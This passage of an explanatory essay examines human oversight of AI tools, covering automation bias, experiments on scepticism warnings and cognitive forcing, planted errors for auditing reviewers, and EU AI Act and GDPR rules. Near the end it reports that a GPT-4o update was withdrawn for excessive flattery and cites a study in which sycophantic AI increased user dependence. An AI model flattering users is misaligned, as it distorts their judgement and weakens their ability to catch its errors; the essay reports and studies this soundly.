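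The largest gap was on questions about finding and fixing errors in code. This is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most, and developers probably get less practice at it when the assistant produces working code or fixes their mistakes for them. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write everything. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn.

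Both experiments were short, and a quiz taken straight after a task doesn't measure skill after years in a job. The developers might have learned more on a second or third project. Knowing a particular library by heart may also become less important, much as most people no longer need to do long division. But someone has to recognise when the AI's code is wrong, and that will be harder for a person who has never worked out how such code behaves.

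An employer may not discover the problem until it needs a reviewer. By then, people whose work has gone to a tool, such as illustrators whose clients now generate their own pictures, may have moved to other jobs. Michigan's agency had laid off many staff in favour of computerised processes before it returned fraud decisions to people. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised the output of engineers at different ranks by broadly similar amounts, so managers couldn't have told from output figures alone which newer engineers could judge code without AI.

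## How much mistrust is healthy

Anyone who can still judge an AI tool's output has to decide how readily to doubt it. Healthy mistrust is a reasoned readiness to doubt an output, or the use of the tool, in proportion to the grounds for doubt. The argument for it is short:

1. AI tools make errors.
2. Many of these errors look like correct outputs.
3. People tend to accept what a tool gives them, including its errors.
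4. Therefore, people who use AI tools need a standing readiness to doubt them.

The first premise is true of every tool described so far, but it leaves out how often each one is wrong. A tool that is wrong once in 10 outputs calls for much more doubt than one that is wrong once in 1,000.

The second premise is also true of many tools, as the generated brain scans showed, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. If wrong outputs look just like right ones to the user, doubting every output won't help her tell which are wrong. She needs other evidence, such as a patient's earlier images or the opinion of a colleague who knows the subject.

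People sometimes trust AI too little. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight, and arbitrators in London dismissed some real cancers that the AI had flagged. Advice to be more sceptical would probably have made these doctors less accurate.

Even if all three premises were always true, the conclusion would also require that people who are readier to doubt reject more wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones. This fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument.

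### Equal suspicion, different results

Suppose an AI tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. Two users each reject 100 of its answers and give the opposite answer. The first rejects exactly the 100 wrong ones and ends up with no errors. The second rejects 100 at random, which corrects about 10 errors and adds about 90. She ends up with about 180 errors, more than the 100 she would have had if she had accepted every answer.

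An employer who measured mistrust by counting rejections couldn't tell these users apart. Urging the second user to be more suspicious would make her results worse, because rejecting 200 outputs at random would leave her with 260 errors. A warning helps only if it leads people to doubt the outputs that are wrong.

### Telling people to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether such a warning works. They had 131 people sort 216 pictures into two categories, first alone and then in a later session with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated, and others sorted coloured shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. The researchers made the advice right about 90% of the time at first, lowered its accuracy in steps to 45%, and then returned it to 90%.

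All the participants learned that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. The researchers told one group simply to make use of its advice. They told the other to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, and added that human intuition was a useful guide to possible errors. The two groups behaved almost identically:

| | Told to be sceptical | Told to use the advice |
|---|---|---|
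| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Accepted right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice after a right answer in the first session | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong answer in the first session | 74.4% | 74.0% |

In a more detailed analysis, the sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice. It may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers ran each task both in a laboratory and online, and the warning seemed to help in only one of these four versions.

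With or without the warning, participants accepted right advice nearly twice as often as wrong advice, but they didn't improve on the AI. Going by the published counts, they were right 66.5% of the time alone and 79.3% of the time with advice, while the advice itself was right 79.7% of the time. They rejected 3,147 wrong pieces of advice but also 3,266 right ones, so they did about as well as if they had accepted all the advice without judging the pictures themselves.

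Participants who reported more trust gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice. General trust therefore seems to affect how much advice people accept more than which advice.

People were also slow to notice that the advice had got worse. Their reported trust didn't clearly change when the advice's accuracy fell to 75%, but it fell when accuracy dropped further. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction, but its results and conclusion agree that trust fell.) After the advice recovered, their performance returned to its earlier level but their trust stayed low. An organisation that surveys its staff about their trust in a tool may therefore learn little about how they use it.

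The participants weren't experts, had only a small bonus at stake, and received the warning only before they started. *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2025) suggests that their experience of the advice may have influenced them more than the warning did.

### A warning that did help

Vicente and Matute (2026) had better results in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. They asked 175 students to diagnose a fictional disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each sample. It was always wrong about the sixth of samples that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and always right about the rest.

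Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the misleading samples. Those who had read that 80% were correct misjudged 20%, and those who had no information about its accuracy misjudged 29%. The three groups did about equally well on the other samples, so the warning doesn't seem to have made students reject good advice. But the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the difference between students who had read about the errors and those who had no information was significant only in the second half of the misleading samples.

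A general warning that AI can make errors helped in a second experiment, but not clearly in a third. In the third, people using the AI misjudged 32% of the misleading samples if they had seen the warning and 35% if they hadn't, while people working without the AI misjudged 4%. The warning may have helped later, after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had seen it then misjudged 15% of these samples, those who hadn't misjudged 24%, and those who had never had the AI misjudged 6%. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had the AI.

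The difficulty of the tasks may explain why a warning worked better here than in the experiment by Peters and Scharlau. Anyone who looked carefully at a tissue sample could usually see the answer, and the AI's errors all concerned one kind of sample. A student who doubted the AI could usually check its answer by looking again. In the other experiment, people working alone were wrong about a third of the time, and the errors in the advice followed no pattern. Participants who doubted the advice had only their own unreliable judgement to check it against. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a hypothesis.

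Earlier psychological research offers some support for healthy distrust. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Mayo, who calls a distrustful state of mind a "double-edged sword" because it makes people more sensitive to false information but also readier to disbelieve true information. Mayo recommends pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, but thinks this helps only people who already know something about the subject.

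People may not pause even when they have the chance. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) showed participants shapes with labels supposedly from an AI. Wrong labels reduced participants' attentional capacity, their overall ability to take in what was on the screen, but the researchers found no sign that this helped participants judge the labels. In a quarter of the trials, participants could ask to see the shapes again before deciding. According to Peters, only a few did, and only a few times.

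Peters also questions whether doubting the AI only when it is wrong is a sensible goal. A user who always knew when the AI was wrong would already know the answer and wouldn't need the AI. This is largely true of mammograms, where judging the tool's answer takes much the same skill as reading the image. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. A lawyer who can't think of a relevant case may need only a minute to check whether the one a chatbot cited exists.

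### What trust should depend on

Lee and See want people's trust in a tool to match its reliability, which researchers call *calibrated trust*. This is a better goal than making everyone more trusting or more doubtful, but a person can achieve it and still accept the tool's errors, because they may know how often it is wrong without knowing which answers are wrong. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, the students without information about the AI's accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time. Their guess was the closest of any group to the true figure of 17%, yet they followed the AI's wrong advice most often.

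The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust what is trustworthy and refuse to trust what isn't, so more trust is not a good aim in itself. She looks first at whoever wants to be trusted. A hospital that followed her advice would publish evidence of how well its AI tool works before trying to make patients comfortable with it.

*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* takes a similar position and adds that people need good reasons for their trust or distrust. Someone who trusts an accurate medical tool because it is convenient will benefit, but she would trust a dangerous tool for the same reason. Someone who distrusts a bad tool because he thinks the company's head belongs to a conspiracy is right only by luck. By contrast, a patient from an ethnic minority has a good reason to doubt a diagnostic tool if its developers trained it only on data from other groups.

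Mistrust isn't healthy just because it turned out to be right. A radiologist who dismisses every tenth mark an AI tool makes will sometimes dismiss a false one, and she may remember those cases as proof of her good judgement.

### When a check is worth its cost

The value of checking an output depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how likely the check is to catch the error, and how much harm that would prevent. A check is worth making if:

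chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

For example, an accountant might use an AI tool that makes a mistake on 3% of tax forms. If reviewing a form catches 60% of mistakes, and each mistake caught saves $2,000, a review saves $36 on average (0.03 × 0.6 × $2,000). If her time costs $60 an hour, reviewing a form is worthwhile if it takes less than 36 minutes.

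This rule leaves out the right answers that she wrongly overturns. Suppose she also spoils 1% of the correct forms, at a cost of $2,000 each. That lowers the value of her review by $19.40 per form (0.97 × 0.01 × $2,000), to $16.60. If she spoils 2%, the review does more harm than good even if her time is free.

The rule also shows why it can be wasteful to doubt everything equally. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 forms involve foreign income, and the tool makes mistakes on 13% of these but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 3%. If each review costs $20 and the accountant never spoils a correct form, the results are:

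| | Cost of reviews | Losses avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 forms | $20,000 | $36,000 | $16,000 |
| Review only the 200 with foreign income | $4,000 | $31,200 | $27,200 |

The accountant gains $11,200 by trusting the tool with most of the forms. To do this, she has to know where it tends to fail, and she can learn that only by checking some forms of every kind.

Peters suggests that the healthy level of distrust may be close to zero when someone uses generative AI for a creative task, and high when she asks it for medical advice. Under the rule, though, doubt about medical advice is useful only if she has some way to resolve it. If she can only reread the answer, she may have almost no chance of catching an error, however suspicious she is. She should then take the question to a doctor, or not use the tool for it at all.

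### Giving up on a tool too soon

People who learn to look for a tool's errors will find some, and may then stop using it even if it is good. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave this problem its usual name in their 2015 paper *Algorithm aversion*. They found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

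A single error is a poor reason to abandon a tool. If a tool is wrong 3% of the time, there is a 46% chance that it will make at least one error in its first 20 outputs. Exactly one error in 20 outputs is a fairly good sign, because it is about 50 times as likely from a tool that is wrong 3% of the time as from one that is wrong 30% of the time. A user who gives up after that error loses all the right answers the tool would have given her. But if the error could have killed someone, she may be right to stop using the tool until she knows why it happened.

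Algorithm aversion isn't inevitable. Peters and Scharlau thought their participants might use the AI's advice less after the period in which it was often wrong, but found no such decline. The participants had seen occasional errors from the start, so the later ones may have surprised them less. They also didn't have to choose between the AI and a human adviser. Having that choice might have made them more likely to turn away from the AI.

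Warnings can also make people distrust a tool without good reason. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if they had seen an explicit warning about bias. A warning should therefore match the tool's actual record. If a hospital puts the same warning on all its AI tools, staff can't use it to decide which ones to doubt.

### Doubting the institution

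So far, the doubts have mostly concerned whether an output is correct. People can also doubt a tool as a whole, or the organisation that uses it, and each kind of doubt needs different evidence:

| Object of doubt | Example | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One output | A radiologist suspects that a marked spot is a harmless shadow | The woman's earlier images or further tests |
| A tool | A hospital suspects that its tool misses cancers on images from a new machine | The tool's results on many images from that machine |
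| An institution | A customer suspects that an insurer uses AI to overcharge her | The insurer's rules and incentives, and how it has treated other customers |

Mistrusting a single output, mistrusting a tool, and mistrusting how an institution uses it are different, and confusing them leads to mistakes. One strange recommendation may justify ignoring that recommendation, but not ignoring the tool from then on. Checking individual outputs may also miss what is wrong with how an institution uses them. An official who checked the arithmetic behind every Robodebt notice could have found it all correct, even though the debts had no lawful basis.

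Ordinary users have more than one kind of doubt about AI. *Motivations, Barriers, and the Potential of AI in Physical Activity Apps* reports interviews with older Americans, several of whom worried about accuracy. One also wanted to know who was behind the technology and whether they had any motive besides giving her information.

Paaßen and colleagues defend doubts about how an institution uses AI. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a justified, careful or negative attitude towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. It can be partly emotional, and may begin as just a feeling that something isn't right.

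Paaßen and colleagues' main example is a health insurer that uses software to estimate a customer's risk of future illness, and raises her premium or refuses to cover her as a result. They think she could be justified in distrusting the software even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer makes more money if it overestimates her risk, and she can't see how the scoring works. One might also think that a machine should never make such an important decision.

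They hold that the company's incentive to overcharge can justify her distrust even if the company never does so. This seems too strong. An incentive to cheat is a good reason to investigate, but her suspicion of cheating should weaken if independent audits keep finding none. Greater accuracy would not answer her other objections, and it could even leave her worse off, since an accurate score may make her uninsurable if she is likely to become seriously ill.

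The insurer's staff want to predict claims, so they should calibrate their trust in the score to its accuracy, and a highly accurate score deserves a lot of trust. The customer wants affordable insurance, and the score's accuracy is no evidence that the company will use it to help her, so she can reasonably mistrust the company's use of even an accurate score.

Paaßen and colleagues explain the customer's position with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A *risk* is possible harm from one's own decisions, while a *danger* is possible harm from outside. The manager who decides to use the software takes a risk, but the customer faces a danger, because nobody asked her. On Luhmann's account, trust involves choosing to take a risk, so it makes little sense to ask her to trust the software, though she can still question the company that uses it.

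### The limits of healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues accept several objections to their proposal. One is that people need a basis for distrust. A doctor can doubt an AI diagnosis because she trusts her own experience of the disease, and a computer scientist with no medical training might doubt it because of a technical flaw in the image. Someone with neither kind of knowledge may not know what to question. People may also fail to notice a fault that doesn't affect them. For example, white users of a face recognition system may never learn that it works badly for people with darker skin.

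Another objection is that people often can't act on their distrust. Workplace rules may require an employee to follow an AI recommendation, and someone who needs welfare benefits can't apply elsewhere. In Michigan, distrusting MiDAS didn't help anyone who had missed the notice accusing them of fraud. Teaching the public to be critical of AI does little to make up for the lack of a working appeals process.

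Distrust can also delay tools that would do good. Paaßen and colleagues reply that the delay is worth it for many current uses of AI, given the record of discrimination, data theft and surveillance, but that depends on the tool. Their reply is convincing for a tool that scores welfare applicants, because the office can usually keep its old procedure during the debate. It is less convincing for a screening tool that finds more cancers, because the delay would harm some patients.

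### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

A patient who learns that her radiologist and an AI tool disagree about her mammogram can't judge the image herself, so she will find it hard to know which of them to doubt. If the AI flagged her and the radiologist cleared her, she may wonder whether the radiologist missed something. In the London study, only about 1 in 26 such women had cancer, so a patient who always sided with the AI would usually have needless tests.

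A patient could reasonably ask why the radiologist disagreed with the AI tool. She can understand an answer like "the spot was there three years ago and hasn't changed", even though she couldn't have found the spot herself. If the radiologist can't give a reason, it makes sense to ask for a second opinion.

Most patients will never hear of such a disagreement and have to rely on the hospital to handle it well. Peters points out that societies often build distrust into their institutions, for example through financial audits and peer review. Investors can rely on a company's accounts partly because an auditor has checked them skeptically. Similarly, a patient who can't check an AI tool has better grounds for trusting a hospital if someone there has the job of looking for the tool's errors.

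## Ways to keep the human check effective

Assigning someone to look for a tool's errors doesn't ensure that she finds them. An organisation can also change when she sees the tool's answer, what appears beside it, how she trains, and whether anyone measures her results. Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly in short experiments with people who weren't experts in the task.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

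If a radiologist records her opinion of a mammogram before the tool's result appears, the result can't influence that first opinion, and she is likely to notice if the two differ. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means adding steps to an interface that make people think before they accept a machine's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. These are the shares of correct ingredients:

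| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the questions the AI got wrong, the forcing steps raised correct answers by 0.66 standard deviations. The share of people who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%, or 0.36 standard deviations. But people without AI still did much better on these questions.

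The forcing steps didn't clearly improve accuracy overall. The published averages imply that, on questions the AI answered correctly, people were right about 67% of the time with a forcing step and about 72% without one, so the steps probably made them miss some good advice. The three steps also didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting.

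Participants found the forcing steps more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The steps most helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy demanding thinking, but these were the people who liked the steps less than immediate advice. An employer who picks the interface staff prefer could easily pick one that leads to more overreliance.

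More recent evidence supports having people make their own judgment before they see an AI's advice when that advice is often wrong. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), 160 trainee teachers received advice about classroom problems, half of it misleading. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a correct final answer. When the advice was right, they had 0.82 times the other group's odds, a difference that could be due to chance.

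With a more accurate tool, even a small loss of accuracy when the advice is right could outweigh a larger gain when it is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice first are correct 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If both of Yan's ratios held, judging before seeing the advice would change these figures to about 77% and 32%. With a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, overall accuracy would fall from 74% to about 72%. Judging first would be worthwhile only if the tool were wrong more than about a fifth of the time or its errors were especially harmful.

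Specialists may also become less willing to accept correct advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested the idea with an AI that judged 92.5% of pairs of faces correctly. Accuracy didn't improve when people had to ask for the AI's advice, or when they saw the advice only if their own answer disagreed with it. People who had to ask did so for about 27% of the pairs, and tended to follow the advice more when they had asked for it.

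Forcing steps can also fail to prevent overreliance, and people can end up clicking through them without thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three such steps didn't reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing steps may even worsen automation bias.

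The AI's opinion has to be independent too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, some clinicians gave their diagnoses to a customised version of GPT-4 before it gave its own. In 48% of a sample of these cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when it answered first. A clinician could mistake this agreement for confirmation. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the clinician's answer from the AI, and the AI's from the clinician, until both have finished.

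The MASAI trial used a limited version of judging first. Radiologists in the AI group read each examination without the tool's marks, then looked at any marks, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). This reduces the concern about anchoring, but the trial didn't compare it with showing the marks immediately. Radiologists who have to form a full opinion of every image also can't save much time by using the tool, though the hospital can still save the second radiologist's time.

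### Forcing steps for longer work

A reviewer cannot write down the answer before seeing a chatbot's draft report, because a report has no single answer. Many systems produce a plan first, so the user can correct a misunderstanding before reading pages of text, but she may approve the plan as carelessly as she would the draft.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts, some with a deliberate error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no extra questions.

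People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who asked "what if", but not significantly less often than those who had no questions. In the unadjusted figures, the assumptions group ranked first for accurate feedback. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. The paper recommends the assumptions questions, but its results don't establish that they are better than having no questions.

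Forcing steps might work better if they appeared only where needed. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose how much help to show people who were recommending exercises, based on how uncertain the AI was, what the person seemed to know and their need for cognition. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those whose support was chosen to improve accuracy did better than those given any fixed kind of help. To use this approach, an organisation must first collect records of how people respond to each kind of help, and may have to do so again when the tool or the task changes.

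In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller objects that ordinary forcing steps still explain only the machine's decision. He proposes that the tool instead offer evidence for and against the options a person is considering. For example, a radiologist who suspects a harmless cyst could see which features fit a cyst and which don't. The tool would then be useful even if the diagnosis it ranked highest were wrong, though faulty evidence could still mislead her.

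### Showing how uncertain the tool is

The EDPS recommends that systems give confidence scores to help people judge their outputs. A score can direct a reviewer's attention, but only if it is lower for the outputs that are wrong. A tool that is right 95% of the time could display "95% confident" beside every answer, which would be accurate on average but wouldn't help anyone find the errors.

Experiments on displaying scores are discouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, adding the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference. Kokje and colleagues describe three earlier studies in which people saw a score for how similar two faces were. The scores did not reduce overreliance on wrong advice in any of them. For the language model that Xu and colleagues tested, confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so displaying it would have done little to help reviewers tell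 them apart.

Before putting scores on the screen, a hospital could check what share of the tool's past errors had low scores. If most did, radiologists could spend longer on images with low scores. If not, the scores might reassure them about images the tool has misread.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

Explanations can mislead people because they usually support the tool's answer, but some expose its mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone.

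In one experiment, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze's path led to, and was wrong on a fifth of the mazes. Some people also saw the AI's suggested path highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the highlighting followed fewer wrong suggestions and answered more accurately.

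The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave the same path in words, such as "left, left, up", people overrelied about as much as those who had no explanation. In another of the experiments, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

A path through a wall is an unusually clear sign of error, and a highlighted patch on a mammogram doesn't give one. The result applies better to a chatbot that links each claim about a contract to the clause it came from, because a lawyer can check the claim by reading one paragraph. However, this check won't reveal a clause that the chatbot left out.

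The same idea could help someone who checks generated pictures. Before she sees a diagram, an anatomist could list the structures it must contain, and then compare the diagram with a verified drawing. This might be quicker than searching the picture without a plan, but it won't help the office worker who doesn't know what to put on the list.

### Practising on the tool's failures

Warnings that a tool can fail have had mixed results, so some researchers have let people experience failures instead. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses in training checked its later recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could be wrong, but they still didn't check everything they should have.

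General training in how to avoid biased thinking is a weaker remedy. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two studies of such training, neither involving AI. In a randomised trial, it reduced mental health professionals' diagnostic errors on written cases, but in the other study, training in forcing strategies didn't help medical students.

Practice should be more useful if it includes the particular errors the tool makes. A hospital could collect images on which its tool missed a cancer or marked a harmless shadow, and have new radiologists read them mixed with ordinary images. This would teach the radiologists what to look for and show the hospital which of them could spot the errors. The main drawback is the time it would take specialists, and the collection would need updating with each new version of the tool.

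### Planting known errors

Errors are easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats partly by planting fake ones. While a security officer examines X-rays of real bags, software sometimes inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb. After she responds, a message tells her that it was a test. She sees threats more often and gets immediate feedback, and her supervisor can see how many of the fake threats she misses.

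An organisation could likewise plant errors in AI outputs. This would ease the problem of paying people to check a reliable tool. In the earlier example, a reviewer might wait weeks to earn a £1,000 bonus for finding the one error in 1,000 outputs. If 20 of every 1,000 outputs were planted errors, a bonus of about £48 for each error caught would cost the employer about the same in total, and the reviewer could earn it about 21 times. A reviewer who approved 100 outputs without reading them would have a 12% chance of escaping notice, down from 90%.

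Planted errors also measure how well the reviewer checks. If she catches 40 of 50, her true rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 67% and 89%. But the tool's real errors may be harder to spot, and she could become excellent at finding crude fakes while still missing them. The planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes the tool has made before.

People who are more ready to report errors can also raise more false alarms. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, rarity mainly changed how much evidence people wanted before reporting a target, rather than how well they could tell targets from other objects. Brief practice with many targets and full feedback kept them more willing to report rare ones afterwards. A benefits office would have to decide whether catching more errors was worth having staff question more correct decisions.

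The office would also have to keep planted decisions from reaching real claimants. In medicine, it is safer to use old images whose outcome is known. British mammogram readers already judge sets of difficult past cases in a scheme called PERFORMS. They know they are being tested, though, so they may do better than in their everyday work.

### Working without the tool

Reviewers could preserve their skills by regularly working without AI. The colonoscopy study suggests that they may otherwise lose them. Out of a similar concern about pilots' manual skills, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable.

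I know of no comparable long-term test with AI tools, so the right amount of practice without them is uncertain. Turning off a useful tool also means losing its benefits during that practice. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 9 percentage points, a clinic that does 100 of its 1,000 colonoscopies without it would find adenomas in about 9 fewer patients. Practicing without AI would have to improve doctors' work on the other 900 enough to make up for this.

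Testing doctors on past cases avoids that problem. Radiologists can read old mammograms without AI, and the hospital can compare their results from year to year. This is harder in colonoscopy, where the doctor also has to move the camera well enough to see a growth, so the test might need a simulator or a second examiner.

### Auditing the reviewers

Many organisations can easily count how often reviewers override a tool. That number alone can't distinguish a good tool from an absent check. Suppose three benefits offices each review 10,000 AI decisions and override 100 of them:

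| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the tool | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions that staff corrected | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| Right decisions that staff spoiled | 10 | 99 | 90 |
| Errors after the check | 20 | 198 | 1,080 |

Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 1%. Office A has a good tool and a good check. Staff in offices B and C choose which decisions to override no better than chance, and office C's tool is also much worse.

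An auditor could tell the offices apart by judging all 100 overrides again, along with 300 decisions that staff accepted. She would find that 90 of the overrides were right in office A, but only 1 in B and 10 in C. Among the accepted decisions, she would expect zero or one error in office A, about 3 in B and about 30 in C.

An auditor needs to sample both the decisions where staff overrode the tool and those where they accepted its output. Overrides show whether staff had good reason to disagree, while accepted decisions show which errors they missed. If staff never override the tool, the auditor has only accepted decisions to examine. Even if the auditor finds no errors in 300 accepted decisions, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, so checking for rare but dangerous errors requires larger samples or deliberately planted errors.

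The auditor should judge each case before she learns what the tool and the reviewer decided. Otherwise the same anchoring that misled the reviewer could mislead her. In this example, an audit adds 400 judgements to 10,000, or 4% more work. It also needs people who can do the task well without the tool, so an organisation that has lost those people can't easily run one.

### What AI companies ask of their models

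How a tool behaves can make checking its work easier or harder. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their chatbots to behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and to express neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports.

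OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user. It ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer last, below no answer. It forbids flattery and says that a user's opinions shouldn't change the model's factual answers. It also discourages behaviour that could make people emotionally dependent on the assistant. Emotional dependence is different from accepting a wrong answer, but a user who treats a chatbot as a friend might also be slower to question it.

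Publishing such rules doesn't ensure that models follow them. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

There is some evidence that people overrely less on AI tools that express uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less and were more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of the wrong ones, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

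*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that people trusted a flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its models mainly by users' ratings might therefore encourage flattery that its own rules forbid. Neither experiment tested whether publishing a behaviour document reduces overreliance, which would require comparing the errors people make when using models trained under different rules.

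### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, welfare decisions and many medical devices. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. An ordinary image generator wouldn't be, so the law doesn't provide an expert check for an office worker who uses one to make a leaflet.

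The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's *provider* and its *deployer*. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The deployer, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

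Providers must also enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they found little in its legislative history to explain why. They mainly criticize the Act for making the provider enable awareness when the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. For example, a software company can put a warning in its manual, but it doesn't decide how many cases a hospital gives each radiologist.

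Awareness is also a modest goal. Peters and Scharlau's warning to be sceptical barely changed what people accepted, and Skitka's instructions to verify had no clear effect. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce, because proving that bias affected a decision often requires knowing what the right decision was. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people use AI, and to hold both parties responsible. An audit of overrides and accepted outputs, like the one above, would be more useful evidence than a signed statement that staff know about automation bias.

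These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. Duties for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and welfare, will start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Hospitals that adopt screening tools before then will have to decide for themselves how to keep the check effective, subject to medical device law and national rules.

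### The limit on solely automated decisions

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. The law allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide suitable safeguards.

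The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates an incentive to add a person who does very little. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by advising that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and considers the relevant information. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't assume that a clerk's signature takes the process outside Article 22.

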